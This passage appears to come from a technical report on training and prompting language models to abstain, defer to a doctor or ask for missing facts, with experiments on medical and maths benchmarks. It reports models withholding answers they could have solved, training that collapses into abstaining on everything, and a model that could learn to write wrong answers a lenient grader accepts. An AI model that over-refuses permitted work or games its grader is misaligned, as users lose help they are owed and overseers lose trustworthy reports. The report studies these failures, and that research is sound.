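In the systems described so far, the model writes a draft and a separate calculation determines who answers. The model can also do this itself, by writing "I don't know" or "a doctor should answer this" instead of a draft. The operator then needs no confidence signal, but has to know when the model will defer.

### What models do without training

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who tested eight models on yes-or-no decisions, also measured how readily each model escalates to a human. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers told the model how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers then plotted the share of cases the model escalated against this accuracy, fitted a straight line, and took the accuracy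 at which the line crosses 50% as the model's threshold.

The thresholds ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line predicts mostly escalation even at perfect accuracy. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. It was 91% for GPT-5-nano, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B, and 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. An operator who switches to another model from the same family could therefore send far more questions to the staff, even with the same prompt.

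The researchers then left out the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. The models were usually overconfident, with average estimates of 76% to 97% and actual accuracy of 75% to 80%. Overconfidence didn't always mean fewer escalations, since Mixtral 8x7B had the highest estimate but also one of the highest thresholds. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

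Telling a model the costs of wrong decisions and escalations helped mainly when it could also reason before choosing. The table shows how often two models made the better choice between acting and escalating when a wrong decision cost four times as much as an escalation. At that ratio, acting is the better choice only when the decision is more than 75% likely to be right.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
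|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, which had to judge their own accuracy when deciding whether to answer. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost up to 100. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model declined any question at any penalty, although the models got between 6% and 36% wrong. On harder, graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o declined 5% with no stated penalty and 21% when the penalty was 100 points. Some models also acted against their own reasoning. On an ambiguous word problem, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the safest course was to say "I don't know" and then gave a wrong number.

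### A reward for withholding an answer

Many models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a training question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess never does worse than "I don't know". Mohamadi and colleagues change this by subtracting a penalty λ for a wrong answer and leaving "I don't know" at 0. An answer with probability p of being right then scores on average

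p − λ(1 − p)

which is above 0 when

p > λ ÷ (1 + λ).

With λ = 3, answering is better than deferring when confidence is above 75%. This matches the earlier threshold when an error is 1 + λ times as bad as a handover.

If someone answers the withheld question, handing it over is worth more than 0. Let its value be c. Answering then pays when p − λ(1 − p) > c, or

p > (c + λ) ÷ (1 + λ).

With λ = 3 and c = 0.6, the threshold rises to 90%.

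A fixed c treats every question as equally easy for the human. In the earlier example, the model's expected grades were 0.70 on question A and 0.55 on question B, and the doctor's, after subtracting the handover cost, were 0.85 and 0.45. If training rewards every handover with the average of the doctor's two figures, 0.65, and errors carry no extra penalty, the model learns to keep A and hand over B, both wrong choices. Rewards of 0.85 for handing over A and 0.45 for B would reverse both decisions, but setting them requires a graded human reply to every training question, or at least an average grade for each type of question. None of the training methods below uses such grades. No human answered the questions their models declined, so strictly speaking these methods teach abstention rather than deferral.

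### Training the decision or training the confidence

Mohamadi and colleagues call their method Reinforced Hesitation and train a separate model for each λ. They compare it with RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a method by Damani and colleagues in which the model writes an answer and states its confidence q. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

reward = y − (y − q)².

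At a stated confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that highest value is p². The reward therefore encourages the model both to be right more often and to state its true chance of being right. The operator sets the threshold for deferring after training, so one model can be used with any penalty.

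The table compares the two methods on 2,538 difficult competition problems from MATH, using Qwen3.5-4B.

| λ | Threshold | Hesitation: right | wrong | withheld | RLCR: right | wrong | withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 11.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 87.3% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 80.9% | 5.8% | 13.3% |
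| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 42.7% | 2.6% | 54.7% |

A penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers and reduced right ones by less than one percentage point. RLCR did about as well at low penalties, but its stated confidence was too coarse for fine control. Raising the threshold from 67% to 83% changed almost nothing, while raising it to 91% withheld answers to over half the problems, many of which the model had solved. The researchers chose the best version of each model using these same problems, so the results probably slightly overstate how well both methods work.

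Reinforced Hesitation also carried over to a new kind of medical question. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on MedMCQA's short recall questions and tested it on MedQA, whose questions describe a patient at length.

| λ | Threshold | MedMCQA: coverage | Right among answers | MedQA: coverage | Right among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 100% | 50.1% | 100% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 50% | 53.8% | 59.3% | 75.6% | 56.6% |
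| 2 | 67% | 21.1% | 75.5% | 26.0% | 72.8% |
| 5 | 83% | 7.3% | 87.0% | 5.6% | 85.7% |

With λ = 10, the model withheld more than 99% of answers on both sets. The reward can't supply missing medical knowledge, so a model this weak can meet a strict standard only by deferring on nearly every question. Both sets are multiple choice, so answers are easy to score, but the results are little evidence of how the model would handle paragraphs that are partly right.

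### When training collapses

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on MedMCQA. They kept the penalty for an error at 1 and varied the reward for "I don't know", so the formula above gives a threshold of (1 + reward) ÷ 2.

| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: right | wrong | withheld | Qwen-3-4B: right | wrong | withheld |
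|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41% |

At an abstention reward of −0.5, a random guess among four options scores as well on average as abstaining, so it makes sense that neither model abstained. At 0.3, Granite withheld every answer, while Qwen still answered most questions. An operator therefore can't take a reward that suits one model and use it on another. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

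Training can also fail to teach abstention. On MATH, where answers are open-ended, Granite wrote "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training, so reinforcement learning had hardly any examples to reward, and the share stayed at zero. Jha and colleagues therefore first trained the model on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. After reinforcement learning, this version got 35% of answers right and 26% wrong, and abstained on the other 39%. The version without that first step got 66% right and 34% wrong. The abstaining version scores higher only if a wrong answer loses nearly four times as many points as a right answer gains.

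Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out a related difficulty in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They score a right answer 1 − τ, a wrong answer −τ and an abstention 0, where τ is the threshold. Training compares each response with the others sampled for the same question. If all of them are answers, raising τ lowers every score by the same amount, so the comparison doesn't change. The model therefore learns about the threshold only from questions on which it sometimes answers and sometimes abstains.

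Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain the opposite failure, in which the model withholds every answer. They reward success with 1, a safe fallback with c and an error with 0. A fallback can be abstaining, undoing a change or handing over the task. They prove that the usual training signal shrinks in proportion to the probability that the model does anything other than fall back, so a model that falls back 99.9% of the time gets almost no signal to try again. Trained with a standard method and c = 0.4, Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended up abstaining on every training problem.

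Their remedy, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(probability of no error).

The logarithm falls steeply as success becomes rare, so the push towards solving problems doesn't weaken. With the same c, the same model solved 21% of the training problems and abstained on 58%.

The new formula also changes what the model should do below the threshold. If an attempt at a problem succeeds with probability a, and a is less than c, the best policy under the ordinary reward is never to attempt it. Under the new reward, the best policy is to attempt it a fraction (1 − c) ÷ (1 − a) of the time, which is 40% when c = 0.8 and a = 0.5. A clinic would probably not want its system to take that risk with a patient's question.

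### Setting the level of caution in the prompt

Training a separate model for every penalty is impractical if the operator wants to change the level of caution from day to day. Mohamadi and colleagues tried training one model with the penalty stated in the prompt. Changing the stated penalty moved its abstention rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 for the separately trained models. A model trained on the average penalty did slightly better, which suggests that the model given the penalty in its prompt had mostly learned to ignore it.

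Arora and colleagues had more success with five verbal instructions, ranging from always attempting an answer to avoiding guesses, each with its own value of c in training. On AIME, a mathematics competition, switching from the boldest instruction to the most cautious one reduced Qwen3-4B-Base's wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% of all problems and its right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. But at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong, even though c = 0.8 should allow only answers with an 80% chance of being right. This follows because it answered at most 20.9% of problems correctly under the boldest instruction, and so at most 17.8% under the most cautious one. RLCR with a threshold gave fewer right answers at the same error rate.

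The effect of the instructions carried over from mathematics to AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable or underspecified questions on subjects such as history and medicine. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of its abstentions that were appropriate with the share of needed abstentions it made, rose from 0.472 with a mildly cautious instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one. A general-purpose model of the same size scored 0.590.

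Training a model to be more cautious can also make it succeed more often. When Arora and colleagues trained a model to play Minesweeper, rewarding it for surviving an unfinished game raised the share of games it completed from 67.4% to 77.4% and reduced the share it lost to a mine from 17.0% to 6.0%. They suggest that safer moves led to positions that were easier to finish.

Prompt instructions could also compensate for the fixed c. An operator could use the cautious instruction for types of question that doctors answer well, and the bold one for questions too vague for anyone to answer well. This would require only an average human grade for each type, but nobody in these experiments tried it.

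### Teaching the calculation

An operator can show the model how to weigh the costs rather than reward it for outcomes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on written calculations that convert the stated accuracy to an error rate, multiply it by the relative cost of an error and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model made the right choice almost every time, even on film preferences, which it had not seen in training. Without a stated accuracy, however, it made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%. It then made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time when an error cost four times as much as an escalation.

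Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, had the model estimate the probability itself. One of their cases describes a student who has passed none of nine courses. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so support is worthwhile if the chance of dropping out is above 100 ÷ 1,100, or about 9%. The researchers first gave the model only the facts and asked for that chance. In a new conversation, they added the costs and asked for both the chance and a decision.

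Without training, six small models with 2 to 12 billion parameters often failed at both steps. When they answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had stated in the same response. Telling a model how harmful a mistake would be also shifted its stated probability by about 0.16 to 0.24 beyond the normal variation between samples, so an operator who includes this information may get a different estimate of the same facts.

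The training examples paired the probability the model gave in the first conversation with the decision that followed from it. After training with the calculation written out, the three strongest models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of cases when the costs appeared in a familiar form. For models trained to give only the probability and the decision, a new subject hardly affected how well the decision followed from the probability. Presenting the costs in an entirely new way, such as a bet instead of an insurance policy, still led to contradictions in 16% to 43% of cases. The stated probabilities, by contrast, shifted two to three times as much on new subjects but hardly more when the costs were presented in a new way.

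Yamin and colleagues also removed one or both costs from some cases, so that no decision was justified. Untrained models that answered without reasoning correctly identified whether any costs were missing, and which ones, in 11% to 43% of cases. Trained models did so in 85% to nearly 100%. A single model did worse at deciding when it also had to check for missing costs. Using one model to check and another to decide gave the best overall results for five of the six models.

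This training makes a model's decisions consistent with its probability estimates, but it doesn't make those estimates accurate. If a model estimates a 95% chance that a wrong blood sugar target is right, it will still send that target to the patient.

### Training for accuracy and leaving the threshold outside

All this training may be unnecessary if an external threshold works as well. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that, at a given coverage, a method can reduce errors only by writing better answers or by choosing better which ones to withhold. TruthRL, which trains with the λ = 1 reward described above, made fewer errors than a threshold on the untrained model because it wrote better answers. It was no better at choosing which to withhold. Of the questions it declined to answer, 84.3% were ones the untrained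 model had got wrong, compared with 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the model only to be accurate and set a threshold on the output of a probe of its activations. They compared this method with three kinds of abstention training, using three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions. Each row below compares average error rates among returned answers at equal coverage.

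| Abstention training | Its error rate | Accuracy training plus threshold |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning (supervised examples) | 29.0% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 26.0% |
| UCPO (rewards that adjust during training) | 32.0% | 22.6% |

The threshold method has only a small advantage over TruthRL. It won 17 of 27 comparisons against three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, and it was slightly worse on average on the two models not built for reasoning. The stronger argument for it is that it makes coverage easier to control. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0.5 should move its threshold from 25% to 75%, but its coverage moved by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. Training isn't always this hard to control, since penalties had a large effect in the experiments by Mohamadi and colleagues. With an external threshold, a hospital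 can change coverage immediately without retraining the model, though it has to refit the probe after accuracy training, which often weakened the model's other confidence signals.

Terven and colleagues also got their clearest gains from an external check, a second version of Qwen3-14B trained to predict whether a given answer was right. On TriviaQA, the system answered 30.9% of questions with an error rate of 14.5% when it used this checker. When it used the original model's calibrated P(True) instead, it answered 20.2% with an error rate of 23.0%. The best of four versions trained by reinforcement learning answered 27.6% with an error rate of 22.1%, but that training used only 504 questions, so the comparison was not fair.

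The checker did not transfer well to NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. The system answered 9.5% of these questions and got 43.0% of those answers wrong, so it would have scored higher under the study's scoring by answering none. The decision to defer is easier to adjust when it is made outside the model, but the operator still needs graded answers from the new subject.

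### Answers withheld unnecessarily

A model can also learn to be too cautious. To measure this, Mohamadi and colleagues took the MATH problems on which each trained model usually withheld its answer and checked how often the version trained without a penalty answered them correctly. It was right 34% of the time on the 154 problems where the λ = 1 model withheld its answer, and 75% of the time on the 878 where the λ = 10 model did. Withholding those 878 answers still makes sense if an error really is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, because answering would score 0.75 − 10 × 0.25 = −1.75 on average.

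That calculation leaves out the doctor's time, even though the doctor would receive about a third of all questions. Accounting for that time lowers c and can make it negative. With λ = 10 and c = −1, the threshold falls from 91% to 82%, so the model should answer more of these questions itself.

Asking again can also recover some withheld answers. On logic puzzles, the λ = 1 model withheld its answer to 19.5% of the puzzles on the first attempt. Repeating the question until the model answered, up to 64 times, reduced that share to 0.5%. The share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and the share of wrong answers rose from about 3% to 7%.

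Mohamadi and colleagues also built a cascade that asks the most cautious model first and passes withheld questions to less cautious ones. On MATH, a cascade of four models with penalties of 10, 5, 2 and 1 got 88.5% of problems right and 6.9% wrong, and withheld 4.6%, using an average of 1.5 queries per problem. Adding the model trained without a penalty produced answers to nearly all the remaining problems, but only about a third of those answers were right. The withheld 4.6% are therefore natural candidates to send to a person, who would improve the result by getting more than a third of them right, leaving aside the time and expense of asking.

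The person would learn little from the model's stated reason for giving up. In 59% of the 44 abstentions the researchers read, the model cited time or effort (such as "This is taking too long") rather than a specific obstacle.

### Rewards from an imperfect judge

The score in training comes from a grader, so training compares the intended threshold with the chance that a draft passes, not the chance that it is right. The earlier correction for grading errors therefore also gives the real threshold:

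(intended threshold − false-pass rate) ÷ (true-pass rate − false-pass rate).

The lenient grader from the earlier example, which passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, lowers an intended threshold of 50% to 40%. The exact matching that rejected 42% of right answers raises the threshold. If it passes no wrong answers, an intended 50% becomes 86% and an intended 75% becomes 129%. No answer can reach 129%, so the model gets the most reward by withholding everything, however good its answers are.

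Terven and colleagues scored answers by exact matching in both training and testing. One of them reviewed 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 marked wrong by exact matching were right. They chose the sample to include different kinds of cases, so 40 out of 150 isn't an overall error rate. In earlier work, they had tried a language model as the judge, but it gave the expected verdict on only 44 of 56 test cases, and they didn't adopt it.

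The formula assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same during training, but they may change because training rewards any answer the grader accepts. If a grader tends to accept long, confident answers about eye drops, the model can learn to write more of them, and the share of wrong answers that pass will rise. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this in their results by scoring the training answers with one model, Qwen2.5-72B, and the test answers with another, gpt-oss-20b. A second grader can reveal the problem, but it doesn't stop the model from learning to write wrong answers that the first one accepts.

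All the rewards in these experiments came from clear outcomes or from short answers marked right or wrong. For a graded reply to a patient, the reward would be the grade itself, and a judge that can't reliably tell 0.6 from 0.8 would give unreliable rewards for answers near the threshold. If the hospital later discovers that its judge was too lenient, it can correct an external threshold by regrading a sample of answers, but it has to retrain a model that learned from the judge's scores.

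## Handing over part of an answer or asking for one missing fact

A long reply may have only one weak passage. Suppose a patient who has had eye surgery asks how to use the drops and when to return to work. The model can explain the drops, but the date for returning to work depends on the patient's record. If the system can only send or defer whole answers, either the doctor writes everything or the patient gets a guess about the date. The system could instead hand only the question about work to the doctor, or ask for the fact it lacks.

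### Single tokens or the rest of the answer

In *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, Rayan and Tewari develop two ways to divide an answer between a model and an expert. Both leave the model unchanged and train only the deferral rule, using surrogate losses like those described earlier.

In token-level deferral, the rule decides before each token who writes it. Let r be 1 for a token that the expert writes and 0 for one that the model writes. The loss for the whole answer is the average over its tokens of

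(1 − r) × (model's loss on the token) + r × (cost of the expert's token)

where the cost can include the expert's own errors. The model reads every token before it writes the next, including those from the expert, so one good word from the expert can keep the rest of the answer on course.

One-time deferral is for an expert who can finish an answer but can't supply single tokens. The rule picks one point, the model writes everything before it, and the expert writes the rest:

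loss = loss of the model's text before the point + cost of the expert's continuation.

The rule can also pick the very beginning, which defers the whole answer, or the very end, which defers nothing. For the patient's question, the expected losses might look like this:

| Handover point | Model's part | Expert's errors and time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first sentence | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
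| After the advice on eye drops | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| None | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |

Under this rule, the model hands over to the doctor after the advice on eye drops. If the patient had asked about work first, the doctor would have had to write both parts, because the model can't take over again. The rule also sets the handover point from the question alone, before the model has written anything.

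Rayan and Tewari tested both schemes on one-sentence summaries of news articles, limited to 20 tokens each. The model was t5-small and the expert was t5-base, a larger model from the same family. They scored summaries by the words shared with a reference summary and averaged the loss over every possible share of tokens deferred to the expert. The table shows how much each method reduced that average compared with random deferral.

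| Method | Improvement | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Token-level, learned rule | 7.6% | 0.9 |
| Token-level, threshold on token probability | 5.5% | 1.0 |
| One-time, learned rule | 2.4% | 4.0 |
| One-time, at the least probable token | −1.5% | 2.1 |
| Whole answer, best of seven methods | 0.4% | 3.5 |

An ideal rule would have improved on random deferral by 15.5%, so the learned token-level rule achieved about half of the possible gain. A simple threshold on token probability achieved about a third without training. The results for one-time and whole-answer deferral are too noisy to distinguish from chance. In training, a token counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the reference summary, so the gains show better word overlap with the reference, not necessarily more accurate summaries.

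One-time deferral did better at planning short routes through 50 cities, where the expert was a program that completes a partly planned route. It improved on random deferral by 11.5%, compared with 6.2% for the best method that deferred whole routes.

Rayan and Tewari mention a human as a possible expert, but token-level handover suits a larger model much better. A larger model can read the text so far and add a token in a fraction of a second, while a doctor would have to reread the draft at every interruption. The system can't combine the interruptions, because the model needs each word before it can write the next. If six of 20 tokens go to the doctor and each takes half a minute, a single sentence takes three minutes of the doctor's time, probably more than writing it from scratch. One-time deferral interrupts the doctor only once. A person might work best on a passage in the middle of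 an answer, but Rayan and Tewari leave that kind of handover to future work.

Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*, had already built a token-level switch between two models, called Co-LLM. Before each token, a small classifier on the base model's activations gives a probability d that a second model, the assistant, should write it. The assistant writes the token if d is above a threshold. Nobody has to mark which tokens to hand over, because training simply raises the probability of the correct next token under the mixture

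(1 − d) × (base model's probability) + d × (assistant's probability).

This raises d wherever the assistant predicts the text better. The table shows the share of mathematics problems solved with LLaMA-7B as the base model and Llemma-34B, a model specialised in mathematics, as the assistant.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, trained on the same problems | 34.5% | 7.6% |
| Llemma-34B | 14.5% | 6.3% |
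| Both together (Co-LLM) | 43.5% | 24.5% |

LLaMA and Llemma together did better than either model alone. In one example, LLaMA wrote out the solution and called Llemma to fill in parts of a formula. The mixture doesn't penalize calls to the assistant, so only the threshold limits how often the system makes them. If the assistant were a doctor, the training would have to include such a penalty.

### Stopping during reasoning

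A model that reasons at length may go wrong long before it reaches an answer, and the system could then stop the draft and hand the question over immediately. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) consider at every token the chance that the finished answer will be right, given the question and the text so far. The system stops as soon as that chance is below the value of the fallback, which may be a person, a larger model or no answer.

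A small network estimates the chance of success from the model's activations. To train it, Davidov and colleagues let the model finish its answers and checked them. They labeled every token of a right answer 1 and every token of a wrong answer 0, so nobody had to judge individual reasoning steps.

The experiments used Phi-3-mini and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K and on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. For comparison, they included rules for giving up either before the model starts writing or at one fixed point in the draft. The table shows the share of right answers on OlympiadBench when the system gave up on 90% of the problems.

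| Model | All problems answered | Best comparison rule | Stopping at any token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 75% | 91% |

These figures cover only the one problem in ten that still got an answer. For Phi-3-mini, correct answers to those problems make up 6.4% of the whole set, so the system left unanswered another 9.6% that the model would have solved. On the much easier GSM8K, both models' accuracy rose from just under 90% to 92% when the system left a tenth of the problems unanswered. A network trained on one set also worked on the other, where it beat all the comparison rules.

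No person or larger model took over the abandoned problems, and the fallback had the same value on every problem. If the fallback were a doctor, its value would be h − c, the doctor's expected grade minus the deferral cost, and would vary between questions. Davidov and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting the fallback value depend on the question and the text generated so far.

If the estimates are exact, the rule provably does at least as well as never stopping and as deciding before the first token. But it can stop too soon. Suppose a successful answer is worth 1, the chance of success is 50%, the fallback is worth 0.6, and the next line of reasoning will show whether the approach works. Stopping now is worth 0.6, while writing one more line and then deciding is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 on average, minus a small penalty for the extra line.

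### Including the value of waiting

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies a penalty to each further token and includes the value of waiting. A small model writes the answer and can defer to a larger model, the expert. The system keeps a running estimate, B, of the probability that the small model's finished answer will be right. After each token, it measures a signal such as the spread of the small model's next-token probabilities, then raises or lowers B by an amount learned from past answers.

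If the only alternative to escalating now were to let the small model finish, the system should escalate when

B < q − (handover cost ÷ error cost) + (tokens left × cost per token ÷ error cost)

where q is the probability that the expert is right. At the last token, this is the threshold for a fallible expert from the start of the report. With q = 0.9, a handover cost of 0.15, an error cost of 1 and 0.002 per token, the threshold is 0.83 at the first of 40 tokens and 0.75 at the last.

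But the system can also continue now and escalate later. Working backwards from the last token gives the best threshold at each point. In Shaikh's simulation, this produced a very different result, with the threshold staying between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last token, where it jumped to 0.75. Because tokens were so cheap, waiting for more evidence was worthwhile unless the draft was almost hopeless.

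In the simulation, the data came from a formula that satisfied the theory's assumptions. The small model was right 60% of the time and the expert 90%. The cost in the table covers tokens and handovers but not errors.

| Rule (simulation only) | Accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Formula above, ignoring later chances to escalate | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Finish every draft, then decide | 95.9% | 0.140 |
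| One constant threshold | 95.8% | 0.111 |
| Best threshold at each token | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The formula escalated 62% of questions after a single token, which explains its poor result. The best thresholds escalated 40% of questions in total, but they were hardly better than a single well-chosen constant threshold. Accuracy could exceed the simulated expert's 90% only because that expert did equally well on easy and hard questions.

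Shaikh also made some of the wrong drafts look exactly like right ones. When 30% of the wrong drafts did, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of questions escalated also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the system needed more help.

The test on real models used Qwen2.5-Coder with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 257 short programming tasks, checked with unit tests. It used a constant threshold, so it didn't test the thresholds that include the value of waiting. The small model alone solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%. Escalating during the draft solved 74.7%. This sent 37% of tasks to the larger model, on average 29% of the way through the draft. Neither model could solve 43 of the tasks, so no escalation rule could have exceeded 83.3%.

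Finishing each draft before deciding whether to escalate reached a similar 75.0% but produced 1.41 times as many tokens as the small model alone, while escalating early produced 0.98 times as many. These totals count tokens from both models equally, although the larger model has more than four times as many parameters, so escalating early probably used much more computation than the small model alone, though still less than finishing every draft.

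Stopping a draft early is less attractive when the fallback is a person. Generating a few hundred more tokens costs almost nothing compared with a doctor's time, and the evidence available early in a draft is weak. In the programming test, the AUROC of the running belief was 0.51 near the start of the draft, about the same as guessing, and 0.76 at the end. A clinic would therefore probably do better to let the model finish before deciding whether to defer to a doctor, unless the wait matters to the patient.

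### Calibrated steps and the whole task

Many systems now work through a task in steps, such as finding a patient's record, reading a test result and then writing the advice. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that multiplying the confidence in each step can give a wrong estimate of the chance that the whole task succeeds, even if the confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated.

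In their example, a single toss of a fair coin determines whether each of a task's two steps succeeds. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 in each is calibrated, and multiplying them gives 0.25. With those same confidences, the task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, but never if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

For any two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

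p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Suppose the model finds the right record 90% of the time and gives the right advice 90% of the time. The product is 0.81. With a correlation of 0.5, the true figure is 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855. If the threshold is 0.85, a system that uses the product hands over a task it should have kept. Lin and colleagues note that an early mistake can lead to later ones, which makes the correlation positive and the product too low.

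Multiplying is exact if each number is the chance that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps did. Alternatively, a step could count as successful only if the task can still succeed after it. But nobody can observe that while the task is running, and estimating it is as hard as estimating the outcome of the whole task. Davidov and colleagues avoid the problem by training their network on the final result instead of on each step. This also accounts for models that notice and correct their mistakes, which multiplying step successes does not.

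Lin and colleagues also measured four models' confidence during real tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in the tasks, so an operator should check calibration separately at early and late steps.

### A missing fact or another person's judgment

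A model may be unsure because it lacks a fact or because the question needs someone else's judgment. Lin and colleagues point out that these call for different responses. If a request could mean several things, the model should ask which one the user intends. If the model lacks knowledge, it should look it up or defer.

The blood sugar question from the hospital in Bangalore may involve both a missing fact and a judgment for the surgeon. If the model lacks only the patient's latest test result, the patient or a nurse can supply it in one line and the model can finish the answer. If the result is unusual and the surgeon has to weigh the risk of operating against the risk of waiting, no single fact will let the model answer the question. The confidence signal could be 0.6 in either case, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

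Asking is worthwhile if the reply is likely to change what the system does. Before it asks, the system can compute

value of asking = average over possible replies of the better option after each reply − cost of the question

where the two options are the model's new expected grade and the doctor's expected grade less the deferral cost.

Suppose a patient asks whether a painkiller is safe. The model's expected grade is 0.60, and the doctor's is 0.70 after subtracting the penalty for deferring, so the system would defer. But it could first ask whether the patient takes any other medicines, with a penalty of 0.02 for asking. Half of patients say no, which raises the model's expected grade to 0.90, so the model answers. The other half say yes, which lowers it to 0.30, so the system defers to the doctor, whose grade is still 0.70. The expected grade with the question is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.70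 − 0.02 = 0.78, which is higher than answering or deferring without it. The model would still average 0.60 if it answered every patient, so the whole gain comes from learning which patients need the doctor.

The calculation also shows that the system should defer immediately, without asking the patient the question, if neither reply would raise the model's expected grade above 0.70.

### Choosing to decide, ask or defer

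In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) tested Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra on medical diagnosis. They presented 50 synthetic patients at four levels of evidence (25%, 50%, 75% and all of it), which made 200 clinical states. In each state, a model could pick a diagnosis from a fixed list, ask for one more piece of evidence, or defer to a clinician. The prompt didn't reveal how much evidence was still hidden.

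At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 states. They differed in 37 of 50 even when they had seen all the evidence. At that point, Qwen asked for more evidence in half the cases, although none was left, compared with 6% for Gemini and 2% for GPT. Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of cases. Part of the difference may come from the settings, since Yang and Wu turned reasoning off for GPT but kept the providers' defaults for the other two.

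They then tested whether Qwen's questions were useful. In 105 states where Qwen asked a question and some evidence was still hidden, they gave it either the fact it had requested or one chosen at random. After that, it had to make a diagnosis or defer.

| Qwen's next action | Fact it requested | Random fact |
|---|---|---|
| Made a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Made the correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
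| Correct, among the diagnoses it made | 64.8% | 66.7% |

Giving Qwen the fact it requested, rather than a random one, had a clearer effect on its willingness to decide than on its accuracy. Even the effect on willingness is uncertain (p = 0.052), and the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). In 24 of the 105 states, the random fact happened to be the one Qwen had requested, which makes any difference harder to see. Still, Qwen's diagnoses were right no more often after a requested fact than after a random one. A system that raises its confidence whenever it receives an answer could therefore send more wrong drafts.

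Yang and Wu also compared the three options with a version in which Qwen could only decide or abstain. With the option to ask, the share of states with a correct diagnosis fell from 52.5% to 39%, while the share with a wrong one fell only from 16% to 15%. Qwen gave up 43 correct diagnoses and avoided 14 wrong ones. This was worthwhile only if clinicians would have done well enough on the deferred cases, but no clinician answered them.

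### Asking during longer tasks

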